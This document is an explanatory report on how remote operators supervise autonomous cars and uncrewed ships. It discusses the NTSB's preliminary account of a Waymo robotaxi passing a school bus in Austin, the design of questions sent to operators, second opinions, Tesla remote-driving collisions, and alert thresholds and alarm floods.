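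The argument for having software resolve uncertainty is that operators lack the time and attention to do it well. *What factors may influence decision-making* (2022), a review of research relevant to autonomous ships, warns that the large amount of sensor data could overload remote operators, particularly if they supervise several vessels. It cites a fatal 1973 accident at Boston's Logan airport, where an aircraft struck a seawall while the crew were trying to interpret an automated flight director instead of watching their altitude, heading and speed. The weak results for confidence labels are another reason not to show operators every uncertainty.

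Whether an operator has time to compare conflicting sources depends on how far the vehicle travels in the meantime. The students who had high transparency and no confidence labels took 10.7 seconds on average to make a correct decision. In that time, a remotely driven car at 50 km/h covers about 150 metres and a ship at 12 knots covers about 66. The remote driver has no time to study conflicting evidence, so the software must slow or stop the car by itself. The ship's operator usually has time to compare radar with the chart, and a robotaxi's operator has time to study the evidence if the car has stopped somewhere safe.

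Letting software resolve uncertainty is also only as safe as the method the software uses, as the Royal Majesty's switch to dead reckoning showed. Software that changes to a weaker source should therefore show a lasting notice, even if the change needs no immediate action from the operator.

Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise in which the system estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts what it explains and when. This avoids relying on operators to request explanations, which brought no benefit in the student experiments. But the system could hide information when several sources fail together, because that is when an operator is likely to be busiest. An adaptive display can safely postpone the reasons for a routine course change, but it should keep showing which sensor supplies the ship's position, how old the reading is and whether an independent source confirms it.

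## Bringing an operator into a case they have not been watching

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and its software sent a question to a remote operator who had not been following the car. The operator gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus while pupils were boarding. An operator who joins a case partway through has only the question, the pictures and a short time to make sense of them, so the operator's answer depends heavily on how designers arrange the handover.

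### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence, partly from video:

1. The bus, travelling west, stopped in the right-hand lane of a road with two lanes each way and a turning lane. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.
2. The Waymo, travelling east, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus in the next westbound lane.
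3. The Waymo's software sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus in the eastbound lane beside the Waymo.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

No crash occurred. The morning was clear and the road dry, so bad weather does not explain the mistake.

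The NTSB calls this account preliminary and has not yet determined a probable cause. It has not published what the agent saw, how long the agent took to answer, whether the workstation offered any answer besides yes and no, or whether the car's software had detected the stop arms. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), therefore overstates the findings. The agent's answer was wrong, but investigators have not said why the agent gave it or why the car acted on it. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

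Waymo had already recalled its software over a different fault involving school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes moved off again because the software calculated that they were in the bus's way. A change in how the software predicted other vehicles' movements had caused this. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin case. In January the car stopped, stayed put and requested help, so the published facts suggest that the same violation came about in a different way.

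NHTSA is examining whether the fix worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says the agency opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total count is hidden and that Waymo reports no citations since March. Citations are an imperfect measure because someone has to record the violation. Koopman points out that most reports come from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses.

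Nobody has published how many of the later incidents involved a remote operator, so the Austin case cannot show how often operators give wrong answers. But each step in it corresponds to a choice a designer has to make.

### The question the operator receives

The Austin prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. A "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that it was a bus with its lights off, or that the agent could not make out any lights. These cases call for different actions, and in the last one the car should wait.

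An operator can answer a yes-or-no question quickly, and software can act on the reply without interpreting a sentence. An open question such as "What is happening ahead?" may bring up something the software has missed, but it takes longer to answer and the software may misread the reply. A short list of observations to choose from is often a good compromise, provided it includes "cannot see".

The same problem arises at sea, for example when a small boat crosses from an uncrewed ship's left. Under the collision rules, an ordinary motor boat would have to give way, but the ship has to keep clear of a boat that is fishing. If the operator wrongly answers that the boat is not fishing, the ship holds its course towards the boat while the crew expect it to turn.

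| Form of question | Road example | Ship example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "School bus with active signals?" | "Is the boat fishing?" | Hides doubt, and "no" may have several meanings |
| List of observations | "Stop arm: out, folded, cannot see" | "Nets or fishing signals: seen, none, view too poor" | Designers must foresee the useful answers |
| Open description | "What is happening ahead?" | "What is the boat doing?" | Slow, and software may misread the reply |
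| Approval of an action | "Pass the bus?" | "Hold course?" | Invites agreement without a check of the evidence |

Designers can also make the safer answer easier to give. Staying behind a bus might take one click, while permission to pass might require the operator to mark the folded stop arm on the picture. An operator who can't find the arm can't release the car by accident. The extra step delays each correct permission to pass by a few seconds, which is acceptable near a school bus but could be too long when the car is blocking an ambulance.

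### Pictures and recent history

Waymo's agents can view live feeds from a car's outside cameras, according to a document on the Oregon Legislature's website. Live video shows only what is visible from the moment the operator joins, when a passing lorry may be hiding a school bus's stop arm. The bus's flashing lights are dark for part of each cycle, so an operator who looks at a single frame, or at video with dropped frames, may see them off.

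The NTSB has endorsed neither of these possible explanations for the Austin answer, but both are reasons to send a short replay with a request. In this case, a useful clip would have started as the car approached the bus and shown the lights begin to flash and the arms swing out. The operator would then have known that the signals had come on and would only have had to judge whether the driver had since turned them off.

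The replay needs a clear border or label so that the operator does not mistake it for live video. It should play once automatically and then switch to live video, because an operator who has to search for the right ten seconds may skip the replay.

History can also mislead an operator. By the time the Austin agent replied, four cars had driven past the bus, all in violation of Texas law. An operator who saw them pass might reasonably have taken this as a sign that the bus was not loading. According to School Bus Fleet, human drivers commit the great majority of the thousands of violations that the Austin school district reports, and where drivers often break a rule, their behaviour is poor evidence of whether it applies.

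A bus could also transmit its presence electronically. Koopman notes that Waymo could have used the tracking apps that show where school buses are, and School Bus Fleet describes HAAS Alert's Safety Cloud, which sends warnings from a stopped bus to approaching vehicles. Such a warning does not depend on the car's cameras, so it would be a valuable independent source for both the software and the operator. The lack of a warning would be only weak evidence that no stopped bus is present, because many buses have no transmitter.

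### Whether to show the software's own classification

The prompt in Austin did not show the operator the software's estimate of the probability that the signals were active. Showing it might have helped, because an operator who reads "stop arm detected, 70%" has a reason to look at the side of the bus again.

However, operators may then simply repeat the software's answer, as the laboratory experiments on automated advice suggest, in which case the centre gets no independent second opinion.

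A sensible arrangement is to collect the operator's answer first and reveal the software's classification only if the two conflict. After the agent answered "No" in Austin, the screen might have shown a picture of the extended arm with the words "Stop arm detected eight seconds ago. Check again." The agent would have judged the scene independently and then had a chance to correct the answer. This assumes the car had detected the arm, which is not publicly known. The method also slows every case in which the software is wrong, so a centre should reserve it for conflicts that affect safety.

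### How long an operator needs

Laboratory work with car drivers gives a rough idea of how quickly people can take in a traffic scene. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road that lasted from 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the cars they remembered on a plan of the road and judged how fast each was moving relative to their own. Their placements improved with clip length up to about 7 to 12 seconds and then levelled off, while their speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds.

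The time an operator needs depends on the kind of advice the centre asks for. Ten seconds may be enough to say where the vehicles are, but not whether a gap in moving traffic is safe. The participants watched an uncluttered animation and had only one task. A remote operator with real video, several camera views and an unfamiliar street will probably need longer, so these figures are better treated as a minimum than a target.

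A visible countdown may encourage operators to guess. If a car is safe where it stands, the request can stay open until the operator is ready, and if the request does time out, the car should stay stopped. Answers also need an expiry time. If an operator correctly reports that a bus has folded its stop arm, but the driver extends it again before the reply reaches the car, the car should discard the reply. The software can detect outdated answers if each one carries the time of the last video frame the operator saw.

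Waiting is not always safe. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey observes that companies, in their plans for losing contact with an operator, assume that the car can reach the roadside without guidance. A car that has requested help because it is stuck in a traffic lane may be unable to do that.

The MASS Code calls for ship operators to have sufficient information and ample time. Designers can work out how much time is ample by adding up the time each step takes. Suppose an uncrewed ship at 12 knots meets a fishing boat coming the other way at 6 knots, so the distance between them shrinks by 0.3 nautical miles a minute. If the operator needs three minutes to understand the encounter and one to decide, and the ship needs four to turn clear, the alert must sound at least eight minutes before the vessels would meet, while they are at least 2.4 nautical miles apart.

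If the ship's radar does not pick up the boat until it is 1.5 miles away, only five minutes remain. A better display might save a minute, but that is not enough. Slowing the ship to 6 knots as soon as the boat appears would stretch the five minutes to about seven and a half, if the change of speed were immediate. The operator would still be half a minute short, so the software has to start the turn without the operator, or the ship has to go more slowly in waters where small boats are common. Whether the operator has "ample time" therefore depends on the ship's speed and sensor range as well as on staffing.

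### A display that appears with the alarm

Thomas Porathe, who studies ship interface design at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, has proposed a display that appears with an alarm and gives the operator just enough information to act. The operator would not have to work out the situation from the radar, chart and engine screens with little time left.

For the fishing boat, such a display might show where the two vessels will be closest, how many minutes remain until then, which vessel must give way, and what the ship's software is set to do and when. It should also state what will happen if the operator does nothing. It can show engine temperatures and the cargo list later.

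It is difficult to decide in advance what counts as "just enough". Designers can prepare for a crossing boat or an engine failure, but a display built for one of these may leave out the evidence that something else is wrong. In the Rosco Poplar near miss, the operator ashore took a grounding alert for a software fault. A line stating that every position came from the same AIS signal, with a button to call the ship, might have settled the doubt about the alert, whereas more detail about the reef would not have.

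A compact display also leaves out whatever the ship's software has missed, so the operator needs to be able to open the radar picture and the camera view from the summary in one action. Porathe presented the display as an untested design concept, so a centre should compare it with its ordinary screens in a simulator before relying on it.

### Second opinions

A wrong answer about a parked van usually wastes a minute, but one about a school bus can kill a child. A centre can therefore ask a second operator to confirm any answer that would release a vehicle near a loading bus, a railway crossing, an emergency scene or a person directing traffic. The same rule could apply on a ship before anyone cancels a grounding alert.

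Bayes' rule shows how much this can add. The following figures are illustrative. A car has stopped for a bus, and its software puts the probability that the bus's signals are on at 70%. Operators answer "No" in 2% of cases where the signals are on and in 97% of cases where they are off.

- Odds before asking: 0.70 ÷ 0.30 = 2.33
- Likelihood ratio of a "No": 0.02 ÷ 0.97 = 0.0206
- Odds after one "No": 2.33 × 0.0206 = 0.048, a probability of about 4.6%

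If passing a loading bus is 200 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait until the probability that the bus is loading is below about 0.5%. One "No" from a good operator is not enough to justify moving, because the operator would have to miss active signals no more than about once in 480 cases.

A second "No" lowers the probability to 0.1%, but only if the second operator's mistakes are independent of the first's. Suppose both see the same frame, in which the lights happen to be dark, and the second operator repeats the first one's mistake half the time. The probability then falls only to about 2.4%, and the car should still wait. The second operator should therefore answer without knowing the first operator's answer, and should see the view from another camera or an earlier part of the recording.

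Second opinions can take little staff time. If a centre receives 5,000 requests a day and 2% of them need a second opinion lasting 30 seconds, the extra work is 50 minutes a day. The delay to each vehicle is harder to predict because the second operator may be busy.

When a car has stopped for a school bus, waiting may be better than asking for help. The bus driver will eventually fold in the stop arms and turn off the lights, and the car's cameras can detect that. The operator becomes useful if nothing changes for several minutes, for example because the bus has broken down with its lights on.

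### Whether the vehicle may reject the answer

All seven companies that answered Senator Markey's office assured it that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the operator's picture was out of date. Waymo wrote that its system can reject a suggestion if it "deems it appropriate". The senator's office replied that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances. It asked whether the agent held a US licence, whether a slow connection had delivered old information, and why the car followed the advice.

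The last question is the most important. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's practice of accepting foreign licences from its agents abroad may well be irrelevant. If the signals had been on for some time, an ordinary delay of a fraction of a second cannot explain the answer, although a frozen picture could.

Zoox's wording raises a problem that a perfect connection would not solve, because a car can check advice only against what its own sensors and software report. It asks for help when that information leaves a question unresolved, so it is least able to recognise a wrong answer to that question. The Austin car's software had not determined whether the signals were active before the agent replied, and nothing published suggests that it had firmer evidence to weigh against the agent's "No".

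The companies' assurance is stronger for physical obstacles. Waymo stated in its recall report that the sensors and software for detecting pedestrians kept working fully while its cars passed stopped buses. A car might therefore reject an instruction to drive at a child it detects, yet accept an answer that sends it past a loading bus. The law requires drivers to stop for the bus partly because a child can step out from a spot hidden from both drivers and sensors. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, according to Claims Journal, and in one of them a driverless car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing.

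One accepted wrong answer disproves the claim that vehicles always ignore unsafe advice. A single case doesn't show how often the protection fails, and the companies have not published how many answers their vehicles reject or how many of those rejections are correct. Anyone judging a centre should ask for both numbers.

Designers can strengthen the protection by checking advice to go more strictly than advice to stay. A stationary car can usually accept "stay" without further checks. Before it accepts "go", the software can check the last half-minute for contrary evidence, such as a stop arm in even a few frames, and return the case to the operator if it finds any. Because the car is already stationary, a single weak detection can justify asking again, even though it would not justify braking on a motorway.

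This rule will sometimes leave a vehicle stuck. A faded advertisement on a parked bus might look like a stop arm in every frame, and the software would then reject each correct "go". The centre needs a way to release the vehicle, such as letting a supervisor override the rejection after viewing the disputed image. The screen must also show the operator that the software rejected the advice and why. Otherwise an operator may assume the advice did not arrive and send it again, or move on to another vehicle and leave this one blocking the road.

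Software that can reject an operator's advice to stay still needs particular care. The earlier Waymo fault arose because the software prioritized getting out of the bus's way over staying still. If similar reasoning could overrule an operator who had advised the vehicle to stay, the operator could not prevent that kind of fault.

### When the operator takes the controls

Remote driving removes some of this protection, because the operator's movements go to the vehicle as commands. Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA describe three collisions after a remote operator had taken over a robotaxi or while one was helping to recover it.

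| Date and place | Situation before the takeover | Collision | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Stopped at the roadside and not moving forward | Over a kerb and into a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | Stopped, with the safety monitor asking for help with navigation | Into a temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | Stopped on a dead-end street | Onto a grassy slope and into a hidden tree stump | 2 mph |

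The first two accounts come from Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, which lists a minor injury in the fence collision. The third comes from Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, which reproduces Tesla's narrative and lists no reported injuries.

All three cars were stationary when the operator became involved, so no operator had to take over in moving traffic. Link delay is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, since during a total delay of 300 milliseconds a car travels about 1.2 metres at 9 mph and less than 30 centimetres at 2 mph. More likely, the operators did not know enough about the ground around the car, but the reports do not give causes or the time each operator spent studying the scene before moving the car.

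Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was in the car in the two Austin collisions. That person could see the kerb and the barricade directly. In a good handover, the monitor would describe the nearest obstacles and agree the route aloud with the operator before the operator moves the car. If the car is empty, the operator has to check every camera and mark the intended path alone. Even those checks might not have revealed the Houston stump, which is a reason to avoid grass and other ground cover that could hide obstacles from the cameras.

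Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) remarks that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports include only events that did. There were three such collisions. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often a takeover ends in a collision.

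The number may also have grown. In his newsletter post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), the Tesla critic Brad Munchen counts five such crashes. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself. He also reports that none of more than 2,700 Waymo and Zoox crash reports describes a remote operator driving. This reflects how the companies use remote operators more than how skilled the operators are, since Waymo says its operators do not drive its cars. More usefully, he found that two of the five Tesla reports did not identify a remote operator in the field meant for it, so people who search crash data for remote driving have to read the narratives too.

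Waymo's tool for the same problem is much narrower. According to Electrek, a specially trained agent can move a stuck car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles, but Waymo told the senator that it had used this only in training. The low speed gives the operator and the car's sensors longer to notice an obstacle. A car four metres from a barricade reaches it in one second at 9 mph and in about four and a half seconds at 2 mph. The fixed angles also make the car's path easy to draw on the screen before it moves. Low speed limits the damage but does not guarantee that the operator will see an obstacle, as the Houston collision happened at 2 mph.

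### When the link fails at sea

An operator may also have to resume supervising a ship after losing the connection. During the break, the ship's software keeps navigating while the operator's information goes out of date. Porathe also proposes running a copy of the ship's software in the operations centre and keeping it synchronised with the original. If the link fails, the copy can continue from the last shared data and show the operator what the ship is probably doing.

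A simple dead-reckoning display would assume that the ship holds its course and speed. A copy of the ship's software could do better by also calculating the turn the ship would probably make to avoid a ferry already in view. When the link came back, the operator could compare the expected picture with the real one, and any difference would show where to look first.

The copy receives no data about events after contact is lost. In ten minutes, a ship at 12 knots travels two nautical miles and may meet a boat that neither version of the software had detected before. If the real ship turns to avoid the boat, the copy will still continue along the old route. Data from coastal radar or AIS stations could reduce the difference between the two positions near land, but would not reach far into the open sea. The screen should therefore show the time of the last message from the ship and an area of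 possible positions that grows until contact returns.

The copy also repeats the original's mistakes. If the ship's satellite position was false when the link failed, both start from the same wrong position, so their agreement is not evidence of where the ship is. This proposal too is a concept, and no operator trial has shown that people would remember they were watching a prediction. It would be sensible to label the display plainly, give it a different background colour and remove any control that cannot reach the ship.

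## Setting alert thresholds and priorities

An operator who isn't watching a vehicle continuously usually learns of a problem through an alert. Someone has to decide in advance how much evidence the software needs before it raises one. Requiring less evidence alerts operators to more of the real hazards but also gives them more false alerts to dismiss.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes this trade-off by sorting every moment into one of four outcomes.

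| | Hazard present | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Hit | False alarm |
| No alert | Miss | Correct rejection |

A detector's sensitivity and threshold determine how often each outcome occurs. Sensitivity is how well the detector separates hazards from harmless events. The threshold is the amount of evidence at which it raises an alert.

Suppose a ship's software predicts, with some error, how closely another vessel will pass, and raises an alert if the predicted distance is under half a mile. Raising the limit to one mile catches more of the dangerous encounters whose distance the software overestimated, but it also triggers many alerts for harmless ones. To reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, the designer has to improve the software's ability to tell the two kinds of encounter apart (its sensitivity) rather than just move the threshold, for example by adding a better radar,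 longer tracking or an independent sensor.

### Why most alerts can be false

In this illustrative case, a hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 one-minute intervals. The table compares two detectors over 100,000 intervals, 100 of which contain a hazard.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards detected | 95% | 85% |
| False alarms in harmless intervals | 2% | 0.2% |
| Hits | 95 | 85 |
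| Misses | 5 | 15 |
| False alarms | 1,998 | 200 |
| Alerts that are real | 1 in 22 | 3 in 10 |

Most alerts are false even at a false-alarm rate of 2%, because that rate applies to 99,900 harmless intervals, while the 95% detection rate applies to only 100 hazards. The share of alerts that are real (the positive predictive value) therefore depends on how common hazards are as well as on the detector. The high threshold raises that share from about 5% to 30% but triples the number of missed hazards.

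The high-threshold detector is also slightly better at distinguishing hazards from non-hazards. Sensitivity (*d′*) is the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate after both are converted to standard deviations on a normal curve. The first detector has a sensitivity of 3.7 and the second 3.9. If a designer raised the first detector's threshold until its false-alarm rate fell to 0.2%, it would detect about 79% of hazards, compared with 85% for the second. Anyone judging a supplier's claim to have cut false alarms should therefore ask how the detection rate changed.

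An operator who supervises six ships for eight hours would receive about 58 false alarms a shift with the low threshold and six with the high one. The low threshold would miss a hazard about once every seven shifts, and the high one about once every two or three. False alarms become a staffing problem on roads, where fleets are larger. With 3,000 robotaxis, about the size of Waymo's fleet, the low threshold would produce 63 alerts a minute. At 30 seconds per alert, handling them would fully occupy 31 people, compared with four or five at the high threshold.

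The low threshold produces 95 real alerts and the high one 85, so the low threshold prevents ten misses. It also produces about 1,800 more false alarms, or 180 for each miss prevented. A missed collision is surely worse than 180 needless checks, so the low threshold is better if operators respond equally well to alerts at both thresholds. If the extra false alarms make operators dismiss more than about a tenth of the real alerts, the advantage disappears.

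Adding a second sensor can help more than either threshold. If two independent detectors each had the low-threshold rates and the software raised an alert only when both found a hazard, it would catch 90% of hazards with a false-alarm rate of 0.04%. About seven in ten alerts would then be real. Two detectors that mistake the same wave or cloud of steam for an obstacle would help much less.

### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

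Researchers distinguish between two ways of depending on an alert system: compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, and reliance, which is not checking while the system is silent. In theory, false alarms reduce compliance because operators learn that many alerts are wrong, and misses reduce reliance because operators learn that the system can stay silent when there is a problem.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if its value left the permitted range. One group had no alert, and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had an alert that was right in 60% of trials. Its errors were all false alarms for one group and all misses for the other, and the researchers told each group which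 kind to expect.

| Measure | No alert system | Perfect | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time when a real alert sounded | 0.91 s, without an alert | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Sensitivity of the students' own decisions (*d′*) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Misses affected students' reliance on the system but not their compliance with its alerts. Students with the miss-prone system responded to alerts as fast as those with the perfect one. They also noticed 95% of the failures it missed because they kept watching the gauge, but this divided their attention and worsened their tracking.

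Students whose system gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a real alert as those with the perfect system, probably because they checked the gauge first. False alarms also made them rely less on the system when it was silent. They tracked the target worse during these periods, although the system never missed a failure and they could safely have ignored the gauge. Their judgements about the gauge were worse than those of students with no alert system.

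Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and may make people distrust the whole system. Frequent sounds may also have disrupted the tracking. The experiment had only about eight people in each group, and the gauge failed in half of all trials. More than half of the alerts in the false-alarm group were real, compared with 1 in 22 for the low-threshold detector, so operators in a centre could react more strongly than the participants did.

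Other studies disagree about which error is worse. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Patrik Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people use alerts, describes experiments by Wickens and Colcombe in which student pilots performed better with an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that gave equal numbers of each. In a simulated chemical plant, Gérard and Manzey found that people changed their behaviour more in response to misses than to false alarms.

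Schuler combined data from several studies and found that people more often obeyed alerts without checking them (compliance) when a larger share of the alerts were real. They also more often trusted silence (reliance) when it was more dependable. In Schuler's own experiment, participants adjusted compliance and reliance separately. Overall, the evidence supports treating the two as different behaviours, but a designer should not assume that false alarms won't reduce reliance.

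### The 70% estimate

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time can be worse than no aid. They took 35 comparisons of people working with and without an imperfect aid, scored each by whether the aid significantly helped or harmed performance, and fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

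Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the American aviation regulator to find out whether software that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more air traffic controllers. They measured the size of each effect, rather than only whether it was significant. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated the crossing point at 65%, close to the earlier figure but with a much wider interval of 39% to 72%.

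The estimate also depends on very few studies. Only two of the 12 showed any harm from an aid, and without those two, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a crossing point. The same research group ran both, with similar tasks, and one was the gauge experiment. The 12 studies also mixed drivers, pilots, air traffic controllers and students, some with one task and some with several.

A detector's reliability score depends on whether the evaluator counts correct silence, meaning no alert when there is no hazard. Reliability in these analyses is the share of all events that the aid handles correctly, including those where it is correctly silent. By that measure, the low-threshold detector in the illustrative case is 98% reliable and the high-threshold one 99.8%. A detector that never raised an alert would score 99.9%, because it would be right in every interval without a hazard. If correct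 silence does not count, the first two detectors score about 5% and 28%.

Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the aircraft software. It passed the 65% mark when they counted a broad set of cases in which it correctly gave no alert, and failed when they counted none. They considered the share of alerts that are real more meaningful for controllers, but found no reliable link between that share and performance in the 12 studies. An operations centre should therefore not use 70% as an acceptance limit. It is better to report the number of false alarms per operator per hour, the share of alerts that are real and the number of hazards missed, and then compare operators' performance with and without the alert.

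Operators may not stop relying on a poor aid on their own. Wickens and Colcombe note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that people may keep depending on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it.

### Access to the evidence behind an alert

An operator who can quickly see what caused an alert can check it instead of simply obeying or ignoring it. Schuler summarises four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant, where the share of real alerts ranged from 10% to 90%. When few alerts were real and participants could not check them, they ignored many, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. They ignored far fewer when they could look at the underlying data. This benefit remained when checking took more effort, but participants began to ignore alerts again when their other task became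 harder.

The evidence might be a five-second clip with a box around the suspected object for a robotaxi, or the radar echo and the last few minutes of its track for a ship. The alert should open this evidence directly, because a busy operator who has to search three screens for it is more likely to guess. As with explanations of advice, the evidence should come from the sensor, not from the software that raised the alert.

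### Likelihood alarms

A likelihood alarm also indicates how probable the hazard is. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each and asked whether each image contained a target. An aid displayed its confidence as 25%, 50% or 75%, which matched how often a target was present.

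With clear images, students followed the aid's confidence closely, reporting a target in 34%, 52% and 77% of cases as that confidence rose. But when the aid was 75% confident, they also reported a target in 63% of the empty images, compared with 36% when they had no aid. When it was 25% confident, they made fewer of these errors, but by the study's figures they found only about three in five of the targets. The aid's confidence affected the students' willingness to report a target more than their ability to detect one, much as the confidence labels on the uncrewed-vehicle software did.

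The description of the aid also affected whether students agreed with it. When the images were poor, students who believed the system was advanced were more likely to agree with it than those who believed it was obsolete, even when its stated confidence was the same. Operations centres should therefore be careful about how suppliers introduce new detection software to operators.

Likelihood information may be most useful to new operators. Schuler found that people who received it adapted to an aid slightly faster than those who had to learn its accuracy from experience.

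A designer can also use likelihood to decide whether an alert should make a sound. Suppose the software applies both thresholds from the illustrative case. Alerts that pass the high threshold are "probable", and 3 in 10 of them are real. Those that pass only the low one are "possible", and they include 10 hits and about 1,800 false alarms, or one real hazard in 181. Sounding an alert for the "possible" group would bring back nearly all the false alarms. It would be better for the software to mark those objects silently on the display and gather more evidence, or to slow the vehicle if slowing is safe.

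### What crews hear on real ships

*Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024), a study for the ship-classification company Lloyd's Register, shows the combined effect of many individually reasonable alerts on one bridge. The research covered 15 crewed ships and 65 officers who stand watch on the bridge or in the engine control room. On two modern passenger ships of the same design, observers on the bridge also wrote down every alert by hand, because no single system recorded them all. The study calls all these alerts alarms.

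| Voyage | Alerts on the bridge | Duration | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minorca to Mallorca | 352 | 15 h 49 min | 22 |
| La Palma to Tenerife | 105 | 15 h 42 min | 7 |
| Strait of Gibraltar, at night | 163 | 2 h 41 min | 61 |

The alert rate was highest near ports and in busy waters, when officers most needed to concentrate. In the Strait of Gibraltar, the officers guessed afterwards that they had heard 50 to 70 alerts, less than half the true number. They had largely stopped using the alerts and were looking out of the windows, while a lookout muted the sounds. Schliemann-Haug was pleased that they looked outside. A remote operator ashore who stopped using the alerts would have only the camera images to rely on, and might not be watching them.

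The large difference between the first two voyages came partly from settings. The first ship followed company policy, while the second ship's captain had ordered less strict settings on the chart and radar displays. The ports and traffic also differed, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference was due to the settings.

A captain of one of the world's largest cruise ships wrote to the researchers about a similar problem. The ship's navigation system had produced 2,748 audible alerts in 14 days. During arrivals, an alert that the ship was leaving its planned corridor sounded every 10 to 15 seconds on 12 displays, loudly enough that the helmsman could not always hear orders. The corridor was narrow to avoid dangers near the pier, and the software kept predicting that the ship would touch its edge. An alert that is useful in open water can become a nuisance in a harbour, so designers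 should let its threshold change with the phase of the voyage.

Averages can hide the worst periods. The process industries define an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. One older cargo ferry in the study was in flood 0.42% of the time, within the usual target of 1%. Its engineers still had 218 floods, the longest lasting an hour, and received 282 alarms in one ten-minute period.

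Thirty of the 65 officers said that during a major fault or demanding operation they always or mostly had to accept alarms without time to read them. About a third said that at least 40% of alarms repeated one from the last five minutes. Some officers muted such alarms without acknowledging them, because an acknowledged alarm would sound again when the condition returned. Designers can reduce these repeated alarms by setting separate limits for starting and clearing an alert. For example, a low-depth alert might start at five metres and clear only at six.

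These results come from a small sample of crewed ships that included no container ships, bulk carriers or crude oil tankers, and observers counted bridge alerts only on passenger ships. Still, the results suggest what would happen if a centre simply forwarded a bridge's alerts to shore. In open sea, the two observed ships averaged 9.5 alerts an hour, so an operator with six such ships would receive nearly one a minute. But high rates are not inevitable. On a chemical tanker that the researchers visited, the engine control room received three alarms during an eight-hour period that included a departure and an arrival.

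### Four priorities at sea

IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010) divides alerts into four priorities by how soon the crew must respond. A road centre could use the same levels. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Priority | Meaning | Ship example | Road example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency alarm | Immediate danger to life or to the ship; act at once | Fire in the engine room | Car has hit a pedestrian |
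| Alarm | Needs immediate attention and action to avoid a hazard | Fishing boat on a collision course | Car stuck on a railway crossing |
| Warning | Needs immediate attention but no immediate action | One of two GNSS receivers has failed | One of several cameras is dirty |
| Caution | Unusual condition that the crew should know about | Chart update overdue | Roadworks due on tonight's route |

An alarm flashes and sounds until someone acknowledges it or the condition ends. The crew can silence it temporarily, but the sound normally returns after 30 seconds unless someone acknowledges the alarm. A warning sounds briefly. If nobody acknowledges it within five minutes, it repeats or becomes an alarm. A caution appears on the display and needs no acknowledgement.

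The five-minute rule could cause problems in an operations centre. If an operator spends six minutes on an emergency aboard one ship, warnings from the other ships may turn into alarms only because the operator was busy. The software should offer those warnings to a colleague before the five minutes are up.

IMO also separates alerts by where the crew can deal with them. An officer has to handle a collision alert at the display that shows the other ship, because a line of text does not give enough information to judge the danger. The crew can acknowledge simpler alerts at a central panel. They can acknowledge some engine alerts only in the engine room, and the bridge display just shows the status of those alerts.

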